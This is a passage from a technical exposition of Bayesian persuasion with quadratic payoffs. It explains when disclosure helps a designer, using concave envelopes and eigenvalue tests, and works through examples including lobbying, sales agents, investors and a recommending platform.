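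## Test whether disclosure can help the designer

Some designers do best by telling the agents nothing, so it makes sense to check whether any signal has a positive gain before looking for a good one. With quadratic payoffs, this depends on the sign of one number or, when there are several agents or several uncertain facts, the signs of a few eigenvalues.

### Plot the payoff against the belief

Kamenica and Gentzkow's test applies to any payoffs, quadratic or not. It is based on the action the agent would take at each possible belief and the payoff the designer would expect from that action if the designer held the same belief. Plotting this payoff against the belief gives a curve, and its height at the prior is the designer's payoff from no disclosure.

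A signal with two messages produces two beliefs, one on each side of the prior. Because these beliefs must average to the prior, the designer's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the corresponding points on the curve. Disclosure therefore helps if some such line passes above the curve at the prior. The best payoff any signal can achieve is the height at the prior of the concave envelope, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below the curve. The envelope has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the curve.

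For the prosecutor in the courtroom example, the curve is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, the curve is 0 and the envelope is 0.6, which is the conviction rate under the best investigation. If the prior were 0.5 or more, the judge would convict without any evidence, so the envelope and the curve would both equal 1 and the prosecutor would have nothing to gain.

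A signal spreads beliefs out around the prior without changing their average. By Jensen's inequality, this spreading raises the average value of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one. For example, the square of 6 is 36, but 3 and 9, which also average 6, have squares that average 45. So if the designer's payoff is a convex function of the belief, any disclosure helps and full disclosure is best, while if it is concave, no disclosure is best. The prosecutor's payoff is neither convex nor concave, which is why his best investigation reveals some information but not all of it.

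Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that requires no drawing. The test is whether there is any news that the designer, if she learned it privately, would rather share than let the agent act on the prior. If there is none, disclosure cannot help. If there is some, and small changes in belief don't change the agent's action, disclosure does help. The designer can sometimes send the welcome news and offset it the rest of the time with unwelcome news too slight to change the agent's action. When the agent has a short list of possible actions, small changes in belief almost always leave the action unchanged. They never do when the agent chooses from a continuous range, so the designer has to look at curvature instead.

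Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, uses the same idea in reverse, to check whether data on someone's choices could have come from a persuader whose aims are unknown. In one example there are two states, the prior is 0.5, and the choices reveal that the person sometimes held the belief 0.4 and sometimes 0.8. At 0.4 the person took an action that is best for any belief between 0.2 and 0.6. A persuader could have replaced the belief 0.4 with 0.2 a third of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time. The person would have taken each action as often as before in each state, so the persuader's payoff would have been the same. But 0.5 is the prior, and a persuader who gains from disclosure can always do better than leave someone at the prior. Hence no persuader who gains from disclosure would have chosen the original signal, whatever their aims.

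### Plot the payoff against the posterior mean

Drawing the curve is practical with two or three states, but with more, a belief has too many dimensions to plot. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the designer's payoff depends on the belief only through the posterior mean, the designer can plot the payoff against that mean instead. Disclosure still helps exactly when the envelope is above the curve at the prior mean.

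However, the envelope's height is now only an upper bound on what the designer can get. Suppose a firm lets a consumer try a product whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she buys if she expects at least 0.6. The prior mean is 0.5, so without a trial she doesn't buy. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a mean of 0 to 1 at a mean of 0.6, so its height at 0.5 is 0.83. But the firm can sell to at most 80% of consumers like her, using a trial that reveals only whether the value is above 0.2. Consumers above that threshold expect a value of 0.6 and buy, while those below it expect 0.1 and don't. Reaching 83% would require the consumers who don't buy to expect 0, which means they would have to be certain that the product is worthless to them.

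The test still works because it only has to show that some gain exists. Suppose some posterior means average to the prior mean and give an average payoff above the curve at that point. Beliefs with those means may not average to the prior itself, but we can add one more belief so that together they do. The added belief also has the prior mean, so it gives the designer the same payoff as no disclosure. The average gain is therefore smaller but still positive.

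### One agent and a quadratic payoff

Return to an agent who wants to match the state and so chooses a = m, the posterior mean. Let the designer's payoff be

αa² + βaω + γa,

where α, β and γ are any constants. A term in ω alone could be added and would change nothing, since no signal affects the state.

The product aω looks awkward because it involves the state as well as the action. But once the message has arrived the agent's action is fixed, and the expected value of ω is m, which equals a. Averaging over messages gives E[aω] = E[a²]. The average action E[a] is the same under every signal, so the γ term drops out of the comparison, and what remains is

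gain = (α + β)Var(a).

The designer can set Var(a) anywhere between 0 and the variance of the state. Full disclosure is best if α + β is positive, and no disclosure is best if it is negative. If it is zero, every signal gives the designer the same payoff. Partial disclosure is never strictly better than both extremes in this problem, so testing whether disclosure helps also identifies the best signal.

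A common case is a designer who wants the action to equal kω + b, where k is the desired response to the state and b a constant bias. The payoff −(a − kω − b)² has α = −1 and β = 2k, so

gain = (2k − 1)Var(a).

The project returns 3 or 9 with equal probability, so the variance of its return is 9. If b = 0, a designer with k = 0.6 wants the action to be 1.8 or 5.4. An uninformed agent chooses 6, and the designer loses 17.64 or 0.36, or 9 on average. An informed agent chooses 3 or 9, and the designer loses 1.44 or 12.96, or 7.2 on average. Full disclosure therefore reduces the average loss by 1.8, which is 0.2 × 9. If k = 0.4 instead, the average loss is 14.4 under no disclosure and 16.2 under full disclosure, so the designer should disclose nothing.

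The cutoff for k is one half because an informed agent moves one unit for each unit of the state and an uninformed agent does not move. The designer wants a movement of k, which is closer to 1 than to 0 when k is above one half. When k is 0.4, a noisy message can make the agent move by 0.4 on average, but the agent then also responds to the noise, and the designer loses more from this extra variation than they gain from the better average response.

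The bias b plays no part, however large it is, because it concerns only the average action.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a lobbying group that pays for a study to influence a politician. The politician chooses the policy, between 0 and 1, that she expects to be best for society. The group's ideal policy puts weight k on the socially best policy and weight 1 − k on a fixed policy more extreme than any the politician would choose. The coefficient is again 2k − 1, so a group with k above one half should pay for a study that reveals everything, however extreme its fixed policy, and a group with k below one half should not commission a study. Neither should pay for a slanted study, but Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies do often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards,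 or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

Whether the bias matters depends on who can commit. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano studied the same preferences in 1991, but in their model the politician commits to how she will respond to messages and the lobbyist commits to nothing. How much the lobbyist communicates depends on both k and the politician's policy.

### Curvature in the action can mislead

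Suppose the designer and the agent have the same payoff, −(a − ω)². Both lose when the agent doesn't know ω, so the designer should disclose it. But this payoff is concave in the action, so applying Jensen's inequality to it directly would wrongly suggest that variation in the action is bad and that the designer should disclose nothing.

Tamura (2012), in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, uses this case to show where the mistake lies. The agent chooses a = m, so the designer's expected payoff after a message is

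m² − E[ω² | message].

The last term varies from message to message, but its average is E[ω²] under every signal. The remaining term, m², is convex. In the formula above, α = −1 and β = 2, so α + β = 1 and full disclosure is best.

A designer who wants the agent to be as wrong as possible has the payoff (a − ω)². This payoff is convex in the action, but no disclosure is best because α = 1 and β = −2, which makes the coefficient on the squared posterior mean −1. The test should therefore use the curvature in the posterior mean, after substituting the agent's response and averaging over the state.

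### When the curve has kinks

The sign of α + β settles whether disclosure can help the designer only if a single parabola describes the designer's payoff at every posterior mean. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, Kishishita and Tsujita (2026) study a problem in which this condition can fail. A firm gives public feedback about an employee's potential, which is either low or high. The employee then privately learns something about a particular project and advises a manager, who decides how ambitious the employee's assignment should be. The advice is cheap talk. All three want a more ambitious assignment when potential is higher, but the employee gives potential more weight than the manager does and so has a reason to exaggerate. As expected potential rises, this reason gets stronger and the manager can believe fewer distinct messages.

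As long as the number of believable messages, n, stays the same, the firm's gain from feedback is a coefficient times the variance of the posterior mean of potential. The coefficient is

s(2 − s) − d²(n² − 1)/3,

where s is the weight the manager gives to potential, d is the employee's weight minus the manager's, and the firm's own weight is 1. The first part is the (α + β) rule for a manager who moves by s for each unit of expected potential: the firm's payoff contributes −s² from the squared action and 2s from its product with the state. The second part is the damage that feedback does to the employee's later advice.

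When n changes with the posterior mean, the firm's payoff follows one parabola up to a threshold and another beyond it, and the slope jumps upwards where they meet. A small spread of posterior means around such a kink always raises the firm's expected payoff, whatever the shapes of the two parabolas. For example, suppose the manager shares the firm's preferences (s = 1), d is 4/3, and potential is 0.05 or 0.20 with equal probability. Without feedback, the employee can send two believable messages, for which the coefficient is 1 − 16/9 = −7/9. Full disclosure gives the posterior mean a variance of 0.005625, so the rule for a single parabola predicts a loss of 0.0044. But the number of believable messages rises to three when potential is low and falls to one when it is high. This adds 0.0064, so full disclosure raises the firm's expected payoff by 0.0020. For a payoff curve like this, the designer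 has to use the concave envelope instead of the single-parabola rule.

### Several posterior means at once

Suppose the state has several components, such as home demand and export demand, each with a prior mean of zero. Let the signal be public, and write x for the vector of posterior means. If actions are linear in x and the designer's payoff is quadratic, the part of the designer's expected payoff that depends on the signal is E[xᵀVx], where V is a symmetric matrix. Under no disclosure x is always zero, so E[xᵀVx] is the designer's gain from disclosure.

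Every symmetric matrix V has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and along each one xᵀVx is a parabola whose coefficient is the corresponding eigenvalue. Disclosure helps exactly when at least one eigenvalue is positive, meaning that at least one parabola opens upwards.

One half of this is immediate. If no eigenvalue is positive, xᵀVx is never above zero, so no signal can beat no disclosure. For the other half, the designer needs a signal that moves the posterior means along the upward-opening direction and no other. Let d be an eigenvector of length 1 with a positive eigenvalue λ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the state, which must be invertible. If the state is bounded, two messages are enough. In state ω, send "up" with probability

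½(1 + ε dᵀΣ⁻¹ω)

and "down" otherwise. Because the state is bounded, a small enough ε keeps these probabilities between 0 and 1. The state has mean zero, so each message arrives half of the time. The posterior means after "up" are

E[ω | up] = E[ω(1 + ε dᵀΣ⁻¹ω)] = ε E[ωωᵀ]Σ⁻¹d = ε ΣΣ⁻¹d = εd.

After "down" they are −εd. Either way the payoff is ε²dᵀVd = ε²λ, which is positive, so the signal beats no disclosure.

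The matrix Σ⁻¹ cancels the correlations between components of the state. If the designer tilted the probabilities with dᵀω instead, the posterior means would move along Σd, and news about one component would also change the estimates of the others. When the state is normal, and so unbounded, the designer can announce the number dᵀΣ⁻¹ω itself, and the posterior means again move only along d. Tamura proves the same result for any continuously distributed state, but less directly, using a theorem from topology to find a yes-or-no message with the right posterior means.

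Tamura's main example is an organisation with two sales agents, each of whom faces a different local market condition ω₁ or ω₂. The principal wants each agent's action to match the local condition and also wants the two actions to be close to each other. In the simplest version the agents care only about matching, and the principal's payoff is

−(a₁ − ω₁)² − (a₂ − ω₂)² − 2(a₁ − a₂)².

Each agent chooses aᵢ = xᵢ, and the same steps as before give the principal a payoff of −x₁² − x₂² + 4x₁x₂ plus a constant. So V has −1 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1, for equal changes in both estimates in the same direction, and −3, for equal changes in opposite directions.

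Let ω₁ and ω₂ be independent and uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, so that each has a variance of 1/12. Full disclosure has a gain of −1/6, so a principal who compared it only with no disclosure would disclose nothing. But the eigenvalue of 1 shows that some signal helps. For example, announcing the average of ω₁ and ω₂ has a gain of 1/12. In the two-message signal, the largest ε that keeps the probabilities valid moves both estimates up or down by 1/12, and the gain is 1/72. That signal is useful for the proof, but announcing the average is better for the principal. When the agents also care about coordination, Tamura's formulas give a different second eigenvalue, but the first is still 1, so some disclosure helps this principal however much anyone wants to coordinate.

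In another of Tamura's examples, V has only zeros on its diagonal. A firm sells at a fixed price and knows both its product's quality and its unit cost. Sales rise with the quality that consumers expect, and the firm earns more from extra sales when its cost is low. The part of its expected profit that depends on the signal is the average of −x₁x₂, where x₁ is the consumers' estimate of quality and x₂ their estimate of cost. The eigenvalues of V are ½ and −½. If quality and cost are independent, the firm gains nothing by revealing quality alone or by revealing both. But if they are also normal with the same variance, the firm gains half of that variance by revealing only quality minus cost. Consumers who see a high figure raise their estimate of quality and lower their estimate of cost by the same amount. They care only about quality, but they now tend to buy more when the firm's cost is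 low.

### The two investors under a public signal

With several agents and a public signal the same method works, because everyone holds the same belief and each action is a function of it. In the game with two investors, each unit invested returns ω − a₁ − a₂ and the state is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the designer's payoff be

cωA − A²,

where A = a₁ + a₂ is total investment. The constant c measures how much the designer wants investment to follow the state, and the second term makes swings in the total costly. The designer's ideal total is cω/2. When c = 1 the payoff is A(ω − A), the investors' joint payoff.

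After a public message with posterior mean x, each investor chooses x/3, so A = 2x/3. The average of ωA is then 2/3 of E[x²] and the average of A² is 4/9 of it, which makes

gain = (2/9)(3c − 2)Var(x).

Public signals help only if c is above 2/3. Informed investors move the total by 2/3 for each unit of the state, and the designer wants it to move by c/2. By the same rule of one half, disclosure helps if c/2 is more than half of 2/3.

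### Private signals need a corrected matrix

When signals are private, an investor's belief about the state does not determine their action. An investor who knows the state responds to it more strongly when the other investor does not know it, so no single curve can show payoffs against beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their method extends to public signals, and to agents who ignore one another, but not to private signals among agents who care what the others do.

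The obedience constraints offer a way round. The designer's payoff depends on the variances and covariances of the actions and on their covariances with the state. For the two investors, obedience requires Cov(ω, aᵢ) = 2Var(aᵢ) + Cov(a₁, a₂). Adding the two equations gives

Cov(ω, A) = (3/2)Var(A) + (1/2)Var(a₁ − a₂).

The state has now disappeared from the right-hand side. Substituting this into the designer's expected payoff, which is c × Cov(ω, A) − Var(A), gives

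gain = ½(3c − 2)Var(A) + ½c Var(a₁ − a₂).

When c is positive, the designer benefits from making the two investments differ, even though the designer's payoff has no term for their difference. For a given variance of total investment, the more the investments differ, the more closely their total must follow the state, because otherwise the investors would not obey their recommendations.

Miyashita and Ui do this for any number of agents and a one-dimensional state. Suppose the designer's payoff is the sum of pᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ over all i and j, plus the sum of wᵢaᵢω over all agents. Agent i's obedience condition is Σⱼ qᵢⱼCov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = rᵢCov(aᵢ, ω), so if rᵢ is not zero,

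Cov(aᵢ, ω) = (1/rᵢ) Σⱼ qᵢⱼCov(aᵢ, aⱼ).

Substituting this for every agent turns the gain into the sum of kᵢⱼCov(aᵢ, aⱼ), where the kᵢⱼ are the entries of the corrected matrix

K = P + (DQ + QᵀD)/2.

Here P is the symmetric matrix of the pᵢⱼ, and D is the diagonal matrix of the ratios wᵢ/rᵢ, where wᵢ is how much the designer values a link between agent i's action and the state, and rᵢ is how much the state matters to agent i. With a single agent who matches the state, K is the number α + β.

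No disclosure is optimal exactly when K has no positive eigenvalue. If K has none, the gain from disclosure, which is the average of (a − E[a])ᵀK(a − E[a]), cannot be positive. This argument uses only the obedience conditions, so it holds for any distribution of the state.

Suppose that K has a positive eigenvalue λ, with an eigenvector d of length 1, and that the state is normal. The designer can aim for actions that vary along d with a small variance t, plus an independent error for each agent with a much smaller variance Ct², where C is a constant. The obedience conditions determine each action's covariance with the state, which is roughly proportional to t. The state must therefore explain a part of the actions' variance that is of order t², and the independent errors add at least that much variance if C is large enough. The joint covariance matrix of the actions and the state is then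 positive semidefinite, so some signal produces it. The designer's gain is λt plus a term of order t², which is positive when t is small.

In the two-investor game P has −1 in every entry, Q = [2 1; 1 2], and both ratios are c. Therefore

K = [2c − 1, c − 1; c − 1, 2c − 1].

Its eigenvalues, which match the coefficients in the formula for the gain, are 3c − 2 for investments that move together and c for investments that move in opposite directions. Under a public signal the two investments are always equal, so only 3c − 2 matters, and disclosure helps only if c exceeds 2/3. Under private signals the investments can differ, so any c above 0 is enough. If c is zero or negative, the designer should disclose nothing.

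The table gives the gain from three obedient signals at three values of c. The rule with opposite errors, from earlier, recommends 0.1ω + ε to one investor and 0.1ω − ε to the other.

| Signal | Total A | Gain | c = 0.1 | c = 0.6 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, public | 2ω/3 | 2c/3 − 4/9 | −0.378 | −0.044 | 0.222 |
| Full disclosure to investor 1 only | ω/2 | c/2 − 1/4 | −0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
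| Opposite errors | ω/5 | c/5 − 1/25 | −0.020 | 0.080 | 0.160 |

When c = 0.6, no public signal helps, but both private signals do. When c = 0.1, all three signals do worse than silence, but a better signal exists because the eigenvalue c is positive. A designer who tried signals one at a time might miss it and conclude that silence is best. One such signal is a weaker version of the third rule, which recommends 0.025ω + ε to one investor and 0.025ω − ε to the other, with the variance of ε at 0.0231 to keep them obedient. Total investment is then 0.05ω, and the gain is 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0025.

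### States with several components

The substitution relied on a one-dimensional state. When the state has several components, agent i's obedience condition fixes only a weighted sum of the covariances between the agent's action and the components, with the agent's own coefficients as weights. The designer can replace the covariances only if the designer's weights are proportional to the agent's. Miyashita and Ui show that disclosing nothing can be optimal only if this proportionality holds for every agent, and it fails for almost all payoffs.

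Suppose a plant manager sets output a equal to expected demand, which is the sum of home demand ω₁ and export demand ω₂. Head office wants output to follow home demand but dislikes changes in output, so its payoff is aω₁ − La², where L measures the strength of that dislike. Substituting a = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the manager's estimates of home and export demand, turns the payoff into (x₁ + x₂)x₁ − L(x₁ + x₂)². A message that raises the estimate of home demand by 1 and lowers the estimate of export demand by 1 − s raises output by only s. The payoff is then s − Ls², which is positive whenever s is between 0 and 1/L. Such an s exists however large L is, so some disclosure always helps. If head office cared about total demand instead, with the payoff a(ω₁ + ω₂) − La², its weights would be proportional to the manager's and the gain from disclosure would be (1 − L)Var(a). Head office would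 then do best to disclose nothing whenever L was above 1.

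## Find the best public signal

Sometimes the designer has to tell everyone the same thing. A central bank, for example, cannot practically write a separate message for every firm and household, and doing so would go against its principles of transparency (Miyashita and Ui). Restricting the designer to one public message makes the problem much easier. With quadratic payoffs and a normal state, the restricted problem has an explicit solution for any number of agents.

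### Many agents with one belief

After a public message, all agents share the same vector x of posterior means and can predict one another's actions, so we can replace the expected actions in the best-response equations with the actions themselves. If we measure actions and states as deviations from their averages, the equations are Qa = Rx. The solution is a = Gx, where G = Q⁻¹R, so each action is a fixed weighted sum of the posterior means. The designer's problem is therefore the same as persuading a single agent who has posterior means x and chooses all the actions by this rule.

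Let the designer's payoff be the sum of pᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ over all pairs of agents plus the sum of wᵢₖaᵢωₖ over all agents and state components, with the weights collected in matrices P and W. As with one agent, the average of aᵢωₖ equals the average of aᵢxₖ, so substituting a = Gx gives

gain = E[xᵀVx], where V = GᵀPG + (GᵀW + WᵀG)/2.

For the two investors, V is the coefficient (2/9)(3c − 2) from the previous section.

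Let S be the covariance matrix of x. The gain is tr(VS), the sum of each entry of V times the matching entry of S. It depends on the public signal only through S, so the designer's problem is to choose S. With a one-component state, either full disclosure or no disclosure is always best, as it was for a single agent, so partial disclosure can be strictly better than both only if the state has several components.

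### Which covariance matrices are possible

By the law of total variance, the state's covariance matrix Σ is the sum of S and the average covariance matrix that remains after the message. Both parts, S and Σ − S, must therefore be positive semidefinite. This means that for any weighted sum of the state's components, the variance of its posterior mean lies between zero and the variance of the sum.

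These conditions also limit the covariance between the posterior means. Suppose the state has two independent components with variance 1, and the posterior means each have variance s and have covariance r. The conditions then require |r| ≤ s and |r| ≤ 1 − s, so the covariance is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when s = 1/2. A designer who maximizes the covariance therefore gives up half the variance that each posterior mean would have under full disclosure.

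Maximising tr(VS) under these two conditions is a semidefinite programme. Every public signal satisfies the conditions, whatever the distribution of the state, so the maximum is an upper bound on the designer's gain. Whether some signal reaches the bound depends on the distribution.

### Reveal the combinations with positive eigenvalues

Tamura solves the programme in closed form. The solution has four steps:

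1. Rescale the state to y = Σ^(−1/2)ω, where Σ^(1/2) is the positive semidefinite matrix whose square is Σ. The components of y are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. Rewrite the payoff in terms of ŷ, the posterior mean of y. Since x = Σ^(1/2)ŷ, the payoff xᵀVx equals ŷᵀMŷ, where M = Σ^(1/2)VΣ^(1/2).
3. Find the eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … of M and perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … of length 1. The numbers zⱼ = qⱼᵀy are uncorrelated combinations of the state's components, each with variance 1, and the gain is the sum over j of μⱼ times the variance of the posterior mean of zⱼ.
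4. Each of these variances is between 0 and 1. The gain is largest if the variance is 1 wherever μⱼ is positive and 0 wherever μⱼ is negative, so the upper bound is the sum of the positive eigenvalues.

If the state is normal, the designer can reach the bound by announcing exactly the zⱼ with positive eigenvalues. The zⱼ are jointly normal and uncorrelated, so they are independent and announcing some tells the agents nothing about the rest. No noisy or non-linear public signal can do better. The designer can also find the zⱼ without computing the square roots, because the weights that zⱼ puts on the components of ω form an eigenvector of VΣ with the same eigenvalue μⱼ.

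The plant manager from the previous section sets output a equal to expected home demand ω₁ plus expected export demand ω₂, and head office has the payoff aω₁ − a². Suppose the two demands are independent and normal with variance 1. Then M = V = [0, −1/2; −1/2, −1], whose eigenvalues are 0.207 and −1.207, and the best public signal announces ω₁ − 0.414ω₂. The manager raises output by half the announced figure. Output therefore rises by half a unit for each unit of home demand, as head office wants, and falls by about 0.2 for each unit of export demand, although head office would prefer no response to export demand. The gain is 0.207, compared with zero from announcing home demand alone and −1 from announcing both demands.

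Miyashita and Ui show that the number of figures a designer needs to announce is at most p, the number of positive eigenvalues of the designer's payoff as a function of actions and states, and at least p minus the number of agents. Here p is 1, so head office could have known in advance that it needed to announce at most one figure. The bounds don't depend on the agents' payoffs, so a designer who is unsure of those payoffs can still work out roughly how many figures to announce.

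The rescaling by Σ matters when the components have different variances. If quality and cost are independent and normal, Tamura's firm with a fixed price should announce quality minus cost, with each measured in its own standard deviations. Consumers also benefit from knowing quality, which adds x₁²/2 to society's payoff, where x₁ is their estimate of quality. When both variances are 1, the best signal for society is 1.618 times quality, minus cost. It removes 72% of the variance in quality, while the firm's signal removes half.

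### A sender and a receiver with different sensitivities

The same problem arises in engineering when a sensor and the controller it reports to are designed for different objectives. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, study a sender who observes a normal state ω and a receiver who wants to estimate ω accurately. The sender's loss is the squared distance between Aω and the receiver's estimate, where A is a matrix. This gives V = A + Aᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. With one component, V = 2A − 1, which gives the earlier rule of one half.

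In their two-component example, the sender wants the receiver's estimates of ω₁ and ω₂ to be close to 0.8ω₁ and 0.2ω₂, so V is diagonal with entries 0.6 and −0.6. The components have variances 1 and 1.5. If they are independent, the sender announces ω₁ and hides ω₂. If their covariance is 0.3, announcing ω₁ also tells the receiver something about ω₂, which hurts the sender. The best message is then ω₁ − 0.12ω₂, which is less correlated with ω₂. Its gain is 0.578, compared with 0.546 from announcing ω₁ alone.

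Munif and colleagues also consider a channel that adds noise to the message and a sender who pays ρ for each unit of signal power, the average square of the message. With one component, the sender now communicates only if A is above one half and

ρ < (2A − 1) × (variance of the state)/(variance of the noise).

If the state has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.5 and A is 0.8, the cutoff price is 1.2. Above that price, the sender does best to send nothing, even though revealing the state would be worthwhile if it were free.

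### Two sales agents who also want to match each other

The previous section used Tamura's example of two sales agents in a version where only the principal cared about coordination. In the full version, agent i has the payoff

−(aᵢ − ωᵢ)² − γ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

and the principal has the payoff

−(a₁ − ω₁)² − (a₂ − ω₂)² − δ(a₁ − a₂)².

The weights γ and δ measure how much the agents and the principal care about coordination. Let γ = 1 and δ = 5. Agent 1's best response is (x₁ + a₂)/2, agent 2's is (x₂ + a₁)/2, and together they give

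a₁ = (2x₁ + x₂)/3, a₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)/3.

The agents' actions differ by only a third of the difference between their estimates. Substituting the actions into the principal's payoff gives, up to a constant, x₁² + x₂² − (7/9)(x₁ − x₂)². So V has 2/9 on the diagonal and 7/9 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1, for estimates that move together, and −5/9, for estimates that move in opposite directions.

As before, let ω₁ and ω₂ be independent and uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. M is then V/12, and the upper bound on the gain is 1/12, or 0.083. Announcing only the average of ω₁ and ω₂ achieves this bound. By symmetry, both posterior means equal the announced average, so both agents choose it and the principal loses nothing from poor coordination. The gain from full disclosure is only 1/27, or 0.037.

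| Signal | Gain when δ = 1 | Gain when δ = 5 | Gain when δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.111 | 0.037 | −0.019 |
| Average only | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The second eigenvalue is positive when δ is below (1 + 4γ)/2. Full disclosure is best up to this threshold, and announcing the average is best above it. For γ = 1 the threshold is 2.5. A principal who considered only full disclosure and no disclosure would disclose everything up to δ = 7 and nothing beyond, and so would choose the wrong signal for every δ above 2.5.

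The threshold rises with γ because agents who care more about coordination need less help with it. A principal who maximises the agents' total payoff has δ = 2γ, since each agent bears the coordination loss separately. This is always below the threshold, so such a principal should tell the agents everything. Withholding information helps the principal only if their weight on coordination, δ, exceeds the agents' combined weight, 2γ, by at least one half.

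### A platform that recommends products

Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, gives an example where full disclosure and no disclosure give the sender the same expected payoff. A platform recommends products to a consumer. The state has two components, the product's value to the consumer, ω₁, and the commission the platform earns if she buys, ω₂. They are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The consumer also has a private cost of buying, uniform between 0 and 1. She buys if this cost is below x₁, her posterior mean of ω₁, so she buys with probability x₁. The platform's expected payoff is therefore x₁x₂, where x₂ is the posterior mean of ω₂.

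With no disclosure, both posterior means are 1/2 and the payoff is 1/4. With full disclosure, the payoff is the average of ω₁ω₂, which is also 1/4 because the components are independent. Announcing only the sum ω₁ + ω₂ raises it to 7/24.

The proof that this is best takes a few lines. For any signal,

4x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)².

The average of (x₁ + x₂)² cannot exceed the average of (ω₁ + ω₂)², which is 7/6, because the posterior mean of the sum can't vary more than the sum itself. Since (x₁ − x₂)² is never negative, the average of x₁x₂ is at most 7/24. Announcing the sum attains this bound, because the consumer then knows the sum exactly and, by symmetry, attributes half of it to each component. Any other optimal signal must also reveal the sum and make the two posterior means equal, so the optimal posterior means are unique. More than one signal produces them, since the platform could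 announce both the sum and the size of the gap between ω₁ and ω₂, without saying which component is larger.

If one product has value 0.9 and commission 0.1, another has value 0.1 and commission 0.9, and the consumer knows which is which, the platform expects 0.09 from each. If she knows only that value and commission sum to 1, she buys either product with probability 0.5 and the platform earns an average commission of 0.5 when she does, so it expects 0.25. The platform gains because pooling the two products makes her more likely to buy the one with the high commission.

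Wang also notes that no signal with a finite number of posterior means can be optimal here, because the consumer must learn the sum exactly. In practice, a coarser signal may be good enough. A platform that announced only whether the sum was above or below 1 would have a gain of 1/36, two thirds of the best possible gain of 1/24.

### When the state is not normal

In the last two examples, the designer reached Tamura's bound even though the state was uniform. To reach it, the designer must reveal the combinations with positive eigenvalues without changing the posterior means of the others. Symmetry made this possible in both examples, and it also does so when the state is uniform on a disc, whichever combination the designer wants to reveal.

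Independence is enough when the combinations are the state's own components. In another of Tamura's applications, a ruling party decides what voters learn about its candidate's policy stance and competence, which are independent. Two groups of voters have opposite tastes in policy. The candidate wins if both groups support him, and wins with probability ψ if only one does. The party's gain is proportional to (1 − 2ψ)(x₂² − x₁²), where x₁ and x₂ are the voters' estimates of his stance and competence. If ψ is above one half, the party benefits from splitting the electorate, so it does best to reveal his stance and hide his competence, whatever the distributions of the two components.

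No signal attains the bound in Tamura's example, where V = [1, 1; 1, 0] and the state is uniform on a square centred at zero. The eigenvector gives the signal 1.618ω₁ + ω₂, and the bound is 0.1348. But when this sum is near its maximum, both components must be near their own maximum of 1/2, so the two posterior means are nearly equal instead of being in the ratio 1.618 to 1. The best linear signal reveals 3ω₁ + 2ω₂ and has a gain of 0.1327, about 2% below the bound.

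To find out whether a different signal could do better, we need a sharper bound. Suppose some convex function f is at least as large as the designer's payoff at every posterior mean. Then the average payoff from any signal is at most the average of f at the posterior means. By Jensen's inequality, that is at most the average of f at the state itself. This bound does not depend on the signal, so any signal that attains it is optimal. In Wang's example, we can use f = (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which exceeds x₁x₂ by (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Its average over the square is 7/24.

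Dworczak and Kolotilin (2023), in *The Persuasion Duality*, interpret f as a list of prices for states and prove that the lowest such bound equals the designer's best payoff. They also prove that some f attains this bound whenever the designer's payoff has a bounded slope, as every quadratic payoff does on a bounded set of states, so every optimal public signal can then be proved optimal this way. Tamura's bound is the lowest one a quadratic f can give, so it can be too high when the state is not normal.

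For two components and a V with one positive and one negative eigenvalue, a change of coordinates turns the payoff into x₁x₂. Dworczak and Kolotilin describe the best signal when the state has a density on a convex set. The posterior means lie on a curve that never falls. If one posterior mean had a higher x₁ and a lower x₂ than another, the designer would gain by merging the two messages, as the platform did with its two products. When the curve is smooth and strictly rising, the signal pools states along straight segments that slope downwards. If the curve is x₂ = h(x₁), the states pooled at (t, h(t)) lie on a line through that point with slope −h′(t).

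The designer announces the same weighted sum in every state only if all the segments are parallel. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that announcing kω₁ + ω₂, for a positive k, is optimal exactly when the resulting posterior means lie on a straight line with slope k. If the distribution is symmetric about the line ω₁ = ω₂, this condition holds for k = 1, so announcing ω₁ + ω₂ is optimal. In Tamura's example the condition holds for no k, so the weights in the best signal vary across messages. The gain from that signal is between 0.1327 and 0.1348.

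Less is known when the state has more than two components or the payoff is not quadratic. According to Dworczak and Kolotilin, Semyon Malamud and Andreas Schrimpf proved that, under regularity conditions, some optimal signal is not random and its posterior means lie on a surface of lower dimension than the state. Wang studies how many posterior means a signal needs. At least one optimal signal produces a distribution of posterior means that is not a mixture of two other feasible distributions. For such a distribution, the set of states divides into convex cells, which may be points, segments or larger regions, and the signal pools states only within a cell. A cell of dimension d contains at most d + 1 posterior means, so a segment has at most two and a two-dimensional cell at most three.

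This result requires the cell edges to have zero probability. When the state has two components and a density, this holds unless the edges form a set so irregular that it has no well-defined area. With three or more components, Wang describes a division into cells whose edges have positive volume, but it is not known whether any signal can produce such a division.

### When there are finitely many states

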